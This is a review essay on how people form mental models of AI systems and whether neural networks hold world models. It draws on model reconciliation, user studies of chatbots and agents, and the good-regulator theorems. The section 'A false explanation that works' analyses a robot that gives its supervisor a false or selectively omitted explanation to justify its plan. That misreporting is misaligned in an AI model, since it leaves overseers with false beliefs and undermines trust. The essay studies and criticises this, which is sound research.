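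Andrews and colleagues keep the core of the theory, that a person and an AI system have a shared mental model to the extent that their models produce the same expectations about the task and about each other. This makes the AI system a member of the team, as Merry and colleagues also propose. The system's task model consists of the parts that represent knowledge about the job. Most systems built for a specific task have nothing resembling a team model, because they make no inferences about the people using them.

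Human teammates can adjust to each other, but designers fix much of an AI system's behaviour in advance. If a system always waits for confirmation before it acts, a user who expects it to act at once is mistaken. Andrews and colleagues argue that in such cases the accuracy of the user's model matters more than its similarity to the system's model.

Nobody knew how best to measure a model shared between a person and a machine, because the method has to work on both. Andrews and colleagues thought an AI system could not easily fill in a rating scale or take part in an interview. A chatbot can now do both, but its answers may not match its behaviour, a problem Rouse and Morris had already noted in human operators. Direct questions about the state of the task and the team seemed the most promising method.

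One review found no study that had taken measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team. Gervits and colleagues claimed in 2020 to have the first evidence that shared mental models benefit teams of people and robots. However, the robots shared a model with one another, and the researchers did not elicit the people's models. Hanna and Richards found that teams of people and virtual agents did better when the people reported more shared understanding, but people can be wrong about how well a teammate understands them.

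### Three models in one robot

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University has tried to give machines an explicit model of the people they work with. In the framework that Kambhampati (2019) sets out in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, the machine has three models, given simpler symbols here:

- R is its own model of the task, including its goals, its abilities and the current situation.
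- H is its approximation of the human's goals and abilities, which it can use to offer help or keep out of the way.
- B is its estimate of what the human believes about R.

In Norman's notation, the robot is the target system t, and the human's actual beliefs about it are M(t). B is a C(M(t)), a description of those beliefs, but it is held by the robot rather than by a researcher.

When the human's beliefs differ from R, sensible behaviour can look foolish. Suppose a rescue robot has to reach a casualty after an earthquake, and its supervisor outside has only the old floor plan. There are three routes:

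| Route | Time | Supervisor's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| North corridor | 3 minutes | Open | Blocked |
| East corridor | 5 minutes | Open | Open |
| West corridor | 8 minutes | Open | Blocked |

The robot takes the east corridor, and the supervisor wonders why it is wasting two minutes. It could clear the rubble from the north corridor and follow the route she expects, but that might take half an hour. It could instead change what she expects, which Kambhampati calls model reconciliation.

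Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, define an explanation as a set of changes to the human's model that makes the robot's plan look right. Let cost(P, M) be the cost of plan P according to model M, and best(M) the cost of the cheapest plan according to M. A set of changes E explains P if two conditions hold:

- cost(P, R) = best(R), so no plan is cheaper according to the robot's own model.
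- cost(P, B + E) = best(B + E), so no plan is cheaper according to the human's model after the changes.

Here P is the route through the east corridor. It takes 5 minutes on the robot's map and no route is quicker, so the first condition holds. It also takes 5 minutes on the supervisor's map, but the best route there takes 3. Telling her that the west corridor is blocked would leave the best time at 3 minutes, while telling her that the north corridor is blocked raises it to 5, so the detour makes sense. Reporting both blockages would also work, but the shortest explanation that meets the conditions, called a minimally complete explanation, includes only the north corridor.

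A short explanation takes less of the supervisor's attention, but she still believes the west corridor is open and might send a paramedic that way. The definition requires only that she accept this plan, which she can do even with poor situation awareness.

A minimal explanation can also stop being enough when the user learns more. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. A user who wonders why Fetch tucks its arm needs to learn only that it cannot move otherwise. But if the user later learns that the torso must also be down, without knowing that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan seems to lack a step. A longer explanation that covers both facts would still hold whatever else the user learned about the robot.

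People also give explanations of this kind when they have a reason to be brief. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues asked students to justify a robot's routes by marking corrections on a teammate's faulty map. The 12 who could say as much as they liked mostly corrected every difference. Most of the 10 who were asked to use as little information as possible gave minimally complete explanations. But participants were less sure that corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary, and many added written comments. Sreedharan and colleagues describe another study, in which most participants who received such explanations correctly judged whether a robot's plan was valid and whether it was the best available.

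### Where the estimate comes from

In these experiments the researchers supplied the faulty map, so they knew exactly what the other person's model contained. The original theory also assumed that this model was known. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that the "mental model" in the calculation is only the machine's estimate of how the user understands the problem. If that estimate is wrong, the robot can produce an explanation that fits the estimate perfectly but does not fit the actual user.

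In search and rescue, the robot can reasonably start by assuming that the supervisor's map is the floor plan they both had before the earthquake. But she may have heard about some of the damage over the radio. If the robot cannot tell whether she knows about each of the two blockages, there are four possible versions of her map, and with k uncertain facts there are 2ᵏ. Sreedharan and colleagues show how to find one explanation that works for every version. Reporting the north corridor does so here, although she may already know about it, and they warn that redundant information can annoy people and reduce their trust.

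The robot could instead ask her what she knows. But asking "Do you know that the north corridor is blocked?" tells her that it is, which is the difficulty Richardson and colleagues raised about elicitation. The distortion is harmless here, because she learns from the question what the robot would otherwise have explained.

Sreedharan and colleagues note that people's behaviour provides evidence about their goals and abilities, which belong in H, but not about what they believe the robot can do. If the supervisor climbs over a pile of rubble, the robot learns that she can climb, but not whether she thinks the robot can. Feedback about the robot's behaviour is more relevant. Kambhampati describes using such feedback to train a program to judge how far a plan departs from what people expect, without working out all their beliefs.

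Even a correct B may not be enough. The definition assumes that the human will find the optimal plan in the updated model, which is much harder with three hundred corridors than with three. It also requires both models to use the same vocabulary. A robot that plans with corridors and doors can tell the human which corridor or door matters, but many current AI systems learn internal representations that do not translate directly into human terms.

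### A false explanation that works

Suppose the west corridor takes 4 minutes instead of 8. Reporting the north corridor alone no longer justifies the 5-minute detour, so the shortest true explanation has two parts. But if both corridors start behind the same door, the robot could say that the door is jammed. This explanation is false, but it satisfies both conditions above because it requires only one change to the supervisor's map and makes the east corridor the best remaining route.

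Sreedharan and colleagues exclude such explanations by also requiring every change to agree with the robot's own model. The goal of making the plan look right does not imply this rule, and a designer could remove it. The researchers observe that the program would then have many more possible changes to search through, so telling the truth may take less computation. The rule still allows misleading omissions. They acknowledge that a minimal explanation could count as a lie by omission when it relies on the human's remaining false beliefs, as the robot's silence about the west corridor did in the first example.

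Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people online about a similar white lie in a rescue. Some judged a person lying to a human teammate, some a robot lying to a human, and some a person lying to a robot. Opinions were split, and approval was highest, at about 60%, when the robot was deceived. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, only the group judging a lie to a robot still approved.

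Sreedharan and colleagues cite this research as showing that lay people seem open to deceptive machines if the team benefits. That reading is generous, because the clearest support was for deceiving a robot. They also caution that a robot that lies for the team's benefit may be wrong about what benefits the team, because its sensors may be faulty or its information out of date. If the supervisor sends someone to force the jammed door, the lie has wasted more time than the second half of the true explanation would have taken.

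### When both sides have a case

An honest explanation can also be false, because model reconciliation moves the human's model towards the robot's, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot's sensor has registered thick smoke as rubble, but the supervisor has just spoken to a firefighter who walked through the north corridor. The explanation "The north corridor is blocked" still meets every condition, including agreement with the robot's model.

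In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) call a disagreement "reasonable" when both parties have grounds for their views. They expect more reasonable disagreements as AI systems take on complex, open-ended work. They distinguish disagreements about how to weigh evidence from disagreements between rival stories. For example, a person and a program might both judge whether an email is a scam by its grammar and its sender's address, but give these clues different weights. The person and the program can compare their weights and perhaps settle on an average. Averaging is a poor solution if one of them already had the weights right. Testing both sets of weights on old emails with known outcomes could show whether that was the case.

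Conflicting stories cannot be averaged. A parole board, for example, may have to choose between a story in which a prisoner goes home to a supportive family and finds work, and one in which he returns to the drug dealers he met in prison. Matthews and colleagues suggest that people tend to treat a disagreement about weights as a technical problem with a tool, and a disagreement about stories as a personal dispute with a teammate. They argue that in the second case the person also has to believe that the AI system is sincere and is working towards the team's goals.

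They call the theory preliminary and offer an experiment as a possible example. Participants judged whether simulated urban scenes contained a threat, alongside a robot that disagreed with them most of the time. Some could question the robot and hear its reasons, and some of these also heard it "think" aloud. The researchers expected this to produce more trust and willingness to compromise than a single message about how the robot worked or a statement that it meant well, but it produced less of both.

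Matthews and colleagues suspect that conversation made the robot seem like an obstructive colleague, whereas people could excuse a tool for making mistakes in a difficult setting. Alternatively, hearing the robot's reasons may have given people more to object to. But in an air traffic control simulation, people were more likely to accept advice from artificial agents that were more humanlike and had a lower rank, so humanlike features do not always cause trouble. Compromising more with a robot helps only when the robot is right.

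With conventional automation, operators have commonly settled disagreements by ignoring the machine and trusting their own judgement. The supervisor could do that here and would be right, but she would not learn when to trust the robot next time. She would benefit more from finding out when the firefighter came through and whether the robot's sensor works through smoke, but a minimally complete explanation would include neither.

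## Thinking of an AI system as a tool or as a person

Matthews and colleagues suspected that people were less forgiving of a robot's mistakes when conversation had made it seem like a colleague. The phaser panel was clearly a tool, but chatbots are harder to classify, and so are AI agents, which carry out long tasks by opening files, running programs and using websites. Users have trouble forming a model of such systems from scratch, so they base one on people or on machines they already know.

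### Why device models fit badly

In *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, Hoefer argues that when a product is built on a large language model, its designers may be unable to provide the complete conceptual model Norman expected, because even they don't fully know how the language model works. Hoefer adds that such products are hard for users to predict because their output varies, people operate them in ordinary language, and they change over time.

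The same request can produce different answers because a language model usually chooses each word partly at random from the likely continuations. Someone can learn what a calculator key does from a press or two, but a few trials are a weaker guide to what an AI assistant will do. If an assistant formats a table correctly 80% of the time, three trials in a row will all succeed about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A user who tests it three times therefore has about an even chance of concluding that it always works.

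A calculator's keys show roughly what it can do, but a text box that takes ordinary language doesn't, because it accepts any request, including ones the system can't carry out. Language is also a social cue, which may lead people to credit the system with human qualities it lacks.

When a system changes, a user's correct mental model of it can become wrong, as in Bansal and colleagues' work on updates. Users can also underrate a system that has improved. Hoefer cites research by Moran on voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, whose users learned early how little the assistants could do and did not test the limits again after the assistants improved.

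Agents add a further difficulty because they act where the user cannot easily watch them. For example, a programmer may trust .gitignore to protect a file of database passwords, because Git leaves out the files listed there when recording and sharing the code. But a coding agent works directly on the project folder, which still contains the file. If the agent opens it while investigating a failed connection, the passwords can become part of the text it sends to the company that runs the language model.

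The programmer's model is correct for Git but not for the agent. Experience might seem to confirm it if the agent's search function skips the listed files and the agent opens one directly only later. Sanchez and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and do not report how many programmers hold this belief.

### Models borrowed from people and machines

Hoefer saw both kinds of borrowing in a study of TellTime, a calendar that turns a spoken account of someone's day into entries. Eighteen people thought aloud while using it. Some dictated one short statement at a time, such as "9 am ate breakfast". One of them said Siri had made them feel rushed when they paused. Another, who knew Zoom's transcription feature, assumed they had to "speak like a computer". Others rambled, mentioned events out of order and corrected themselves, as they might with a friend.

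Expectations borrowed from talking to people matched the calendar's behavior better here, because it could generally handle a rambling account. The computer science students were the most cautious, while participants with less technical experience were more willing to experiment. Some of the cautious participants became more conversational over time. Hoefer doesn't report how many people spoke in each way, so this is an observation rather than a measured effect.

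The same kind of model can mislead people about how a system reaches its results. Google PAIR, which publishes advice on designing AI products, gives the example of an app that tags photographs automatically. A new user is likely to assume that it recognises faces and figures as a person would. But the app may find hundreds of pictures of a friend and still miss those that show her from behind, which most people who know her would recognise. Treating the system like a person helped people in the calendar study phrase their requests, but it does not help the photo app's user work out which pictures to check.

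Nielsen (2026), in *UX Roundup*, claims that users hold just two mental models of AI, tool and coworker. He bases this on a study by Jacy Reese Anthis and others, who analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.4 million tweets and interviewed 57 AI professionals. Articles and tweets show how people argue about AI in public, which may differ from what they expect when they use it. Nielsen recommends watching what users do, and suggests that someone who calls AI "just a tool" and then thanks it holds the coworker model. But thanking a chatbot may be a habit, like that of Norman's calculator users, who kept pressing ENTER when they knew it was unnecessary.

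### Experiments on autonomy and sentience

Thinking of an AI system as a person can mean several things, including believing that it acts on its own goals (autonomy) and that it has feelings and sensations (sentience). *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, by Pauketat and colleagues, reports four experiments that separated the two. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and 2,702 American adults took part.

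Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Other participants read that Corion could do none of this. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. The first experiment varied only autonomy, the second varied only sentience, and the third and fourth varied both.

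| Reaction | Effect of autonomy (three experiments) | Effect of sentience (three experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a mind in Corion | Increased in all three | Increased in all three, by more |
| Moral consideration for AI | Increased in all three | Increased in all three |
| Seeing AI as harmful | Increased in all three | Increased in one, no change in two |
| Support for banning advanced AI | No change | Increased in one, decreased in one, no change in one |

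On a scale from 0 to 100, autonomy raised average perceived mind by about 28 points in the first experiment, and sentience raised it by about 45 in the second. Part of the increase from sentience is close to a restatement of the description, since participants rated whether Corion has feelings after reading, in the sentient version, that it does.

The effects on moral consideration and threat were much smaller, but in some ways more informative, because those questions were about robots and AI in general. Reading a page about one imaginary assistant shifted people's views of the whole category. On a seven-point scale of how well AI deserves to be treated, autonomy added about 0.6 points in the first experiment. Sentience added about 0.3 points in the second, just short of statistical significance, but a second measure of moral consideration rose significantly. Pauketat and colleagues conclude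 that sentience increases moral consideration more than autonomy does. The two larger experiments support this, but the first two point slightly the other way.

Participants also inferred capacities that the description did not mention. In the first experiment, where the description did not mention feelings, they rated the autonomous Corion about 30 points higher on sentience than the other version. In the second, where it did not mention independence, they rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher on autonomy. These effects were far smaller in the later experiments, where everyone read about both capacities.

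This may explain the inconsistent results on threat. Sentience made AI seem more harmful only in the second experiment, when readers could assume that a feeling machine would also act on its own. Once the description stated whether the AI acted on its own, sentience no longer affected how harmful it seemed, but autonomy still did. Pauketat and colleagues favour this explanation, though they note that ChatGPT appeared between the second and third experiments.

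Nobody in these experiments used Corion, and reading that a machine has feelings is different from coming to suspect it while using it. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) examined about 75 hours of conversation with a chatbot called Day. It found that persistent, probing replies, such as "I want to know more about how that made you feel", made people see more intention in the chatbot. A system can therefore give this impression without any statement about its inner life.

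### What users of agents believe

Users of workplace agents seem to think more about search engines, project teams and instructions than about minds. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) summarises a study in which Brachman and colleagues had 24 employees of a large technology company look for information with an agentic chatbot. Seventeen described the chatbot in terms of search, and only nine mentioned concepts such as large language models. Many judged answers by simple features such as length instead of the credibility of the sources, and participants were highly confident in some incorrect answers.

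Describing the chatbot as a search tool was reasonable, since participants were using it to search, but the comparison fails for the answers it gives. A traditional search engine lists pages written by other people and shows where each came from, while a chatbot composes new text that may not match its sources. Sixteen participants wanted more detail about how the system worked, and 11 of them opened the details provided.

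People who build agents have richer models. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built or experimented with multi-agent tools, in which several AI agents divide up a job and pass work to each other. Some compared the agents to a team with a product manager and an engineer. One compared them to a plumber, an electrician and a carpenter on a construction site, and to an office where front-desk staff deal with the customer while others work behind the scenes. Others thought of them as small software components that each take an input and return a predictable output.

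All these comparisons capture the division of labour. One participant explained that a smaller task has a higher chance of success. But splitting up a job also creates more places where it can go wrong. If five agents each do their part correctly 95% of the time, and none catches another's mistakes, the whole job succeeds only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Participants had seen one agent's error feed into the next, and had seen agents repeat the same unproductive steps until a person noticed. The plumber comparison fails here because a plumber who found the walls missing would probably report it. The software comparison fails too, because the agents' output isn't predictable.

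The participants knew about these failures, so they weren't relying on the comparisons alone. The interviewer had asked them to describe multi-agent AI, which invites analogies. People may explain a system with an analogy but use a different model to operate it.

*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared beliefs about AI and people more directly. Sixteen professionals at Google, where the researchers also worked, each chose a months-long project and wrote one brief for a human colleague and another for an AI system. The briefs averaged 175 words for the colleague and 346 for the AI. The paper likens the human brief to a compass, because it gave a goal but left open how to reach it, and the AI brief to railway tracks, because it prescribed sources, outputs and stopping points.

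Participants expected an AI system to follow instructions literally and miss their purpose. One worried that, if told to use a database, it would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a human colleague would see that a simple one was enough. They also expected it to continue when it should stop and ask. One designer wrote a brief that required the AI to report daily, then gave it permission to explore as widely as it saw fit. Nobody wrote such a permission for a human colleague, who would assume they had it.

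Distrust was only part of the reason for the extra length. Participants also thought an AI system could absorb any amount of material without feeling overwhelmed or insulted, whereas a colleague's attention was limited. They therefore saw the AI as worse than a person at judgement but far better at reading, which fits neither the tool model nor the coworker model very well. They said their ideal AI collaborator would question a flawed plan, as a good colleague does, but they wouldn't have to motivate or thank it.

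Nobody gave the briefs to an AI system, so the study cannot show whether the step-by-step instructions were necessary. Some may have been as unnecessary as the clipped sentences that people dictated to the calendar. The participants wrote for systems such as Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. Petridis and colleagues expect people to need step-by-step instructions less as systems get better at inferring what they want. But if users of agents behave like users of Siri and Alexa, they may keep writing such instructions after they no longer need to.

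### Fewer human-like cues, or better use of them

Designers disagree about whether an AI system should seem like a person. Diefenbach, Ullrich and colleagues argue in *Design for Calibrated Trust in AI* that it should seem less like one. When people talk to each other, eloquence suggests knowledge, hesitation reveals doubt, and a good friend will say something unwelcome. A chatbot, however, can be eloquent about something false, gives no reliable sign of its uncertainty and tends to agree with the user. Diefenbach and colleagues also complain that companies contradict themselves by designing the system to invite people to talk to it as if to a human, then warning them in a disclaimer that it is only a machine and that they must check everything.

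They doubt that disclaimers or lessons in AI literacy can solve this. They would rather change the design, for example by marking which statements are less certain. Similarly, bollards near a kindergarten slow drivers more than a sign does. They argue for this approach but did not test it in an experiment. The studies of Corion and Day support one step of the argument, that descriptions and conversational style affect how much mind or intention people see in a machine. Neither tested whether removing such cues makes people better at telling good answers from bad ones.

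Google PAIR recommends keeping some human-like cues but using them carefully. A chatbot that calls itself "I" shows people at once that they can talk to it, but PAIR warns that people then expect it to understand language almost perfectly. This warning is dated, because the guidance discusses assistants such as Cortana and Alexa, and today's language models understand ordinary requests well. PAIR's other advice still applies. It advises designers to tell people at the start what the product cannot do and that it is not human, to let them experiment with actions they can undo, and to reintroduce a feature when it has changed noticeably. The guidance draws on dozens of Google's own user studies, but the details are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check them.

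Published evidence for working with people's expectations is encouraging but indirect. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) found that users had conflicting models of a system that answers questions in dialogue. Adapting the system's behaviour to those models made conversations more efficient and successful, and users thought better of them. But this approach changed the system to suit its users, whereas Google PAIR wants to change what users expect. The calendar study is more relevant, since talking as if to a friend worked, but Hoefer did not compare versions with more and fewer human-like cues.

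The two positions are partly compatible. A chatbot can accept ordinary speech without claiming to have feelings or sounding sure of everything. To settle the remaining disagreement, researchers could give two groups the same chatbot, with the same errors, but remove the human-like cues for one group. The better design would be the one whose users accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

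Neither position would help the programmer in the password file case, whose mistake came from knowing Git, not from seeing the agent as a person. Nielsen recommends that an AI system show its plan before it acts and report afterwards what it read and skipped. Only the plan would come in time to protect a password.

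## Whether people and neural networks have models in the same sense

A programmer forms a mental model of a coding agent, and the agent may also have a model of the files it works on. According to an argument from control engineering, people and machines both need models because anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. By this argument, skilled operators must have mental models of the ships and power stations they control, and an AI system that is good at reaching its goals would need a world model, an internal structure that represents how its environment behaves.

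Rouse and Morris accepted the argument as applied to people and wrote of the "logical necessity" of mental models. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray also used the argument. He described an operator's mental model as a homomorph of the plant, a simplified copy in which several of the plant's states count as one. How much the argument proves depends on the theorem behind it.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

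Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator whose actions, together with the state of a system, determine an outcome. They measure its success by entropy, which is higher the more the outcome varies and is zero if the outcome is always the same. Suppose a caretaker sets a radiator each morning according to the weather, and the room then reaches these temperatures:

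| Weather | Radiator off | Radiator low | Radiator high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 10°C | 15°C | 20°C |
| Cool | 15°C | 20°C | 25°C |
| Warm | 20°C | 25°C | 30°C |

Only one rule gives the same temperature every day: high when it is freezing, low when it is cool, and off when it is warm.

The proof first shows that when a regulator is as good as possible, all the actions it takes in a given state lead to the same outcome. If the caretaker sometimes chose low and sometimes high on cool days, the room would sometimes reach 20 degrees and sometimes 25. Always choosing the setting that produces whichever of these temperatures was more common overall would reduce the entropy. The proof then notes that if several actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state, and Conant and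 Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system. They acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful, but call them unnecessarily complex.

The caretaker's "model" is therefore a list of three instructions. It resembles the task-action mapping that Young distinguished from a surrogate, because it pairs situations with actions and leaves out the results. Someone who knew only these instructions could not predict that the room would reach 10 degrees if the radiator stayed off on a freezing day. In a building whose heating adjusted itself perfectly, the best rule would be to do nothing in any weather, and that rule would also count as a model. The measure of success is also odd, since a room always at 5 degrees scores as well as one always at 20.

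Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain must model its environment, which would have made Craik's hypothesis a theorem. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth complains of their paper's "most misleading title and summary". He explains that the theorem shows the best regulator acts *as if* it had worked out the system's state and then chosen a suitable action, but not that it does this internally. The proof also assumes perfect observation of the state, so the regulator doesn't need to infer it.

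Wentworth gives conditions under which an ideal regulator does have to store something like a model. Information must arrive in stages, the regulator must store no more of it than it needs, and the later information must determine which of many problems the regulator faces. For example, an operator might read the gauges at eight o'clock, lose sight of them, and at nine have to deal with any one of a hundred emergencies. The operator should remember whatever could matter in any of them and nothing else. Wentworth proves that the ideal memory is equivalent to a probability for each possible state of the plant. This is closer to situation awareness than to a mental model, because it represents what the plant is doing rather than how it works. But the operator would need some knowledge of how the plant works to infer its state from the gauges.

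### Letting the world do the work

Most operators can keep looking at what they control, which weakens the argument further. A driver stays in lane by watching the lines and correcting whenever the car drifts. The driver needs a rule for steering based on what they see, but no inner picture of the road, because the road is in view. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that all intelligent behaviour could arise this way, since the world is its own best model.

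In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accept that many robots and simulated creatures do their jobs without any apparent model, but prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently with what it senses. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which an observer could interpret as having an unchanging belief that the door is in an acceptable position. Virgo and colleagues regard this interpretation as valid but trivial, and expect many systems to fall somewhere between the doorstop and a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue.

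Good control therefore does not prove that an operator has a mental model in Carroll and Olson's sense, a causal understanding of the system that the operator can run mentally before choosing an action. Better evidence comes from tasks in which people cannot simply watch the system and correct it. People who had studied the diagram of the phaser panel, for example, worked out a procedure they had not been taught. A helmsman who centers the rudder early may also be running a model of the ship, but may instead have learned a rule of thumb for when to do it.

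### Whether capable machines must learn a world model

Brooks's claim covers machines as well as people. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) respond to it in *General agents contain world models* with a stronger theorem than Conant and Ashby's. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent can pursue many different goals, each with several steps, and comes reasonably close to the best possible success rate, a researcher can use its choices to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each result. So the agent must have learned this information, whatever its design.

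The method is to give the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot has learned to push a stiff door that opens 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to infer that figure from the robot's choices. Before pushing the door ten times, the robot must choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most k times or more than k times. If k is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice and succeeds 65% of the time. If k is 7, "at most 7" is better and succeeds 62% of the time. A capable robot will therefore switch from "more than k" to "at most k" when k rises from 6 to 7, and the researcher can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. A robot that had not learned how often the door opens could switch at the right point only by luck.

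The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent gets better and can handle longer goals. Let p be the true probability of a result, n the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ the proportion by which it may fall short of the best possible success rate. The error in the estimate of p is then at most:

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent that falls up to 10% short, the error for the stiff door is at most 0.22 if the agent can handle goals with 11 steps and 0.07 if it can handle 101. In experiments with a small simulated environment, the method also worked fairly well on agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything around them.

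The theorem does not apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, because its choices may contain no information about these probabilities. Even for agents that also care about later results, Richens and colleagues prove only that the information is implicit in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their result goes further than Conant and Ashby's because it yields predictions as well as actions, but it does not show that the agent runs an inner simulation.

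### A street map learned from taxi directions

Existing networks may not be competent enough for the theorem to apply. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised a way to test what a network has learned. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" and "north", and the networks never saw a map. One network learned from the shortest routes, one from routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and one from random wandering.

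Almost every turn that all three models ranked as most likely was legal, so by the usual measure they had learned the streets. But a system can pass that test without having learned much. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about where any disc is.

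Their own test compares different routes to the same place. Suppose two taxis with the same starting point and destination reach the same corner, one by going east and then north, the other by going north and then east. The same streets are now open to both, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after either route. If it allows "north, north, west" after one route but not the other, it does not treat the two routes as leading to the same place. Its top prediction for the next turn may still be legal in both cases, and the usual measure would then miss the mistake.

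The researchers also forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones.

| The network learned from | Legal next turns | Equivalent routes treated alike | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Almost 100% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest routes in varying traffic | Almost 100% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
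| Random wandering | Almost 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on random wandering handled detours well and distinguished different places almost perfectly, but it treated equivalent routes alike only half of the time. When the researchers drew a map from its routes, the map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. They then drew a map from correct routes to which they had added random mistakes at the network's error rate. This second map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random mistakes on top of an accurate map could not explain the flaws in the first.

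People's models can be incoherent, like the novices' separate explanations of drying towels and evaporating puddles. So although Vafa and colleagues call the networks' world models incoherent, this does not show that networks lack models in the sense that people have them. Nobody gave the Manhattan test to taxi drivers, and a driver who knows the way from a corner when coming from the station, but not when coming from the airport, would fail it.

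A network can also predict events without representing their causes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force acting on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravity should have needed only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The formulas that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. Similarly, a householder with the valve theory can correctly predict that a higher setting burns more fuel but is wrong about how the furnace works.

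### Explaining a system as if questioning a colleague

If a network can have something like a mental model, perhaps researchers can elicit it as they would a person's. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) propose this for medicine in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that an AI system can count as a member of a clinical team and that eliciting mental models helps team members understand each other, so explaining an AI system is like eliciting a colleague's mental model.

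The claim about membership is modest. Merry and colleagues point out that people already treat assistants such as Siri and Alexa as having some agency, but they don't say that this is equal to human agency. Their first example is a set of coloured charts in a New Zealand handbook, which doctors can use to look up a patient's risk of heart disease by age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and other factors. The charts explain a statistical formula, and the example hardly needs the claim about membership, because few doctors would regard the formula as a colleague.

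The claim about teams is harder to accept, because surgeons and nurses probably learn what to expect of each other mainly by working together. In the study that Merry and colleagues use as an example, researchers had operating-room staff sort cards to show the order of tasks and who was responsible for each. Card sorting could reveal dangerous misunderstandings, but it is a research procedure, not how team members usually come to understand how they work together.

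Merry and colleagues' conclusion is more useful than their argument for it. They say a good explanation must suit its purpose and audience, and use language the audience understands. A table of coefficients may explain the heart disease formula to a statistician, but not to a patient who wants to know what to change. An explanation must also be an "accurate expression" of the model, meaning that someone could use it to reproduce the model's results.

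One of their examples seems to fail this last requirement. LYNA is a neural network that highlights possible cancer in images of lymph nodes, and Merry and colleagues count the highlighted areas as accurate representations. The highlights can help a pathologist find a tumour, but nobody could use them to predict what LYNA would highlight on the next slide.

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) separate explaining something from making it understandable. They argue that complexity can make an explanation harder to follow without making it any less of an explanation, and they use "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. This division fits elicitation, where a researcher first has to describe a surgeon's mental model accurately and can then consider how to present it to the nurses.

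### Where a network differs from a colleague

The word "model" refers to different things in people and in neural networks. The two also differ in how much of their inner workings researchers can examine, which concepts they use, and what causes the errors in their accounts of themselves.

When AI engineers speak of a model, they usually mean the trained network, a file of numbers that they can copy. Researchers infer a person's mental model from what the person says and does, and Rouse and Morris note that Wickens called it a "hypothetical construct". Its counterpart in AI is whatever inside the network represents its surroundings, rather than the network itself, and researchers have to infer that too. The term "world model" also has several uses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the systems that people call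 world models.

This affects Merry and colleagues' analogy. Explaining the heart disease formula means translating a known model into a more convenient form, while eliciting a surgeon's mental model means discovering what the model is. Explaining a large neural network is more like eliciting the surgeon's model, because engineers can have all the network's numbers without knowing what they represent.

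Being able to inspect a network's numbers is still a great advantage. Rouse and Morris thought that the "black box" of human mental models would never be completely transparent, whereas Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, could examine the inside of the network from the orbit experiment to find out why it had failed. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit appeared inside the network as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

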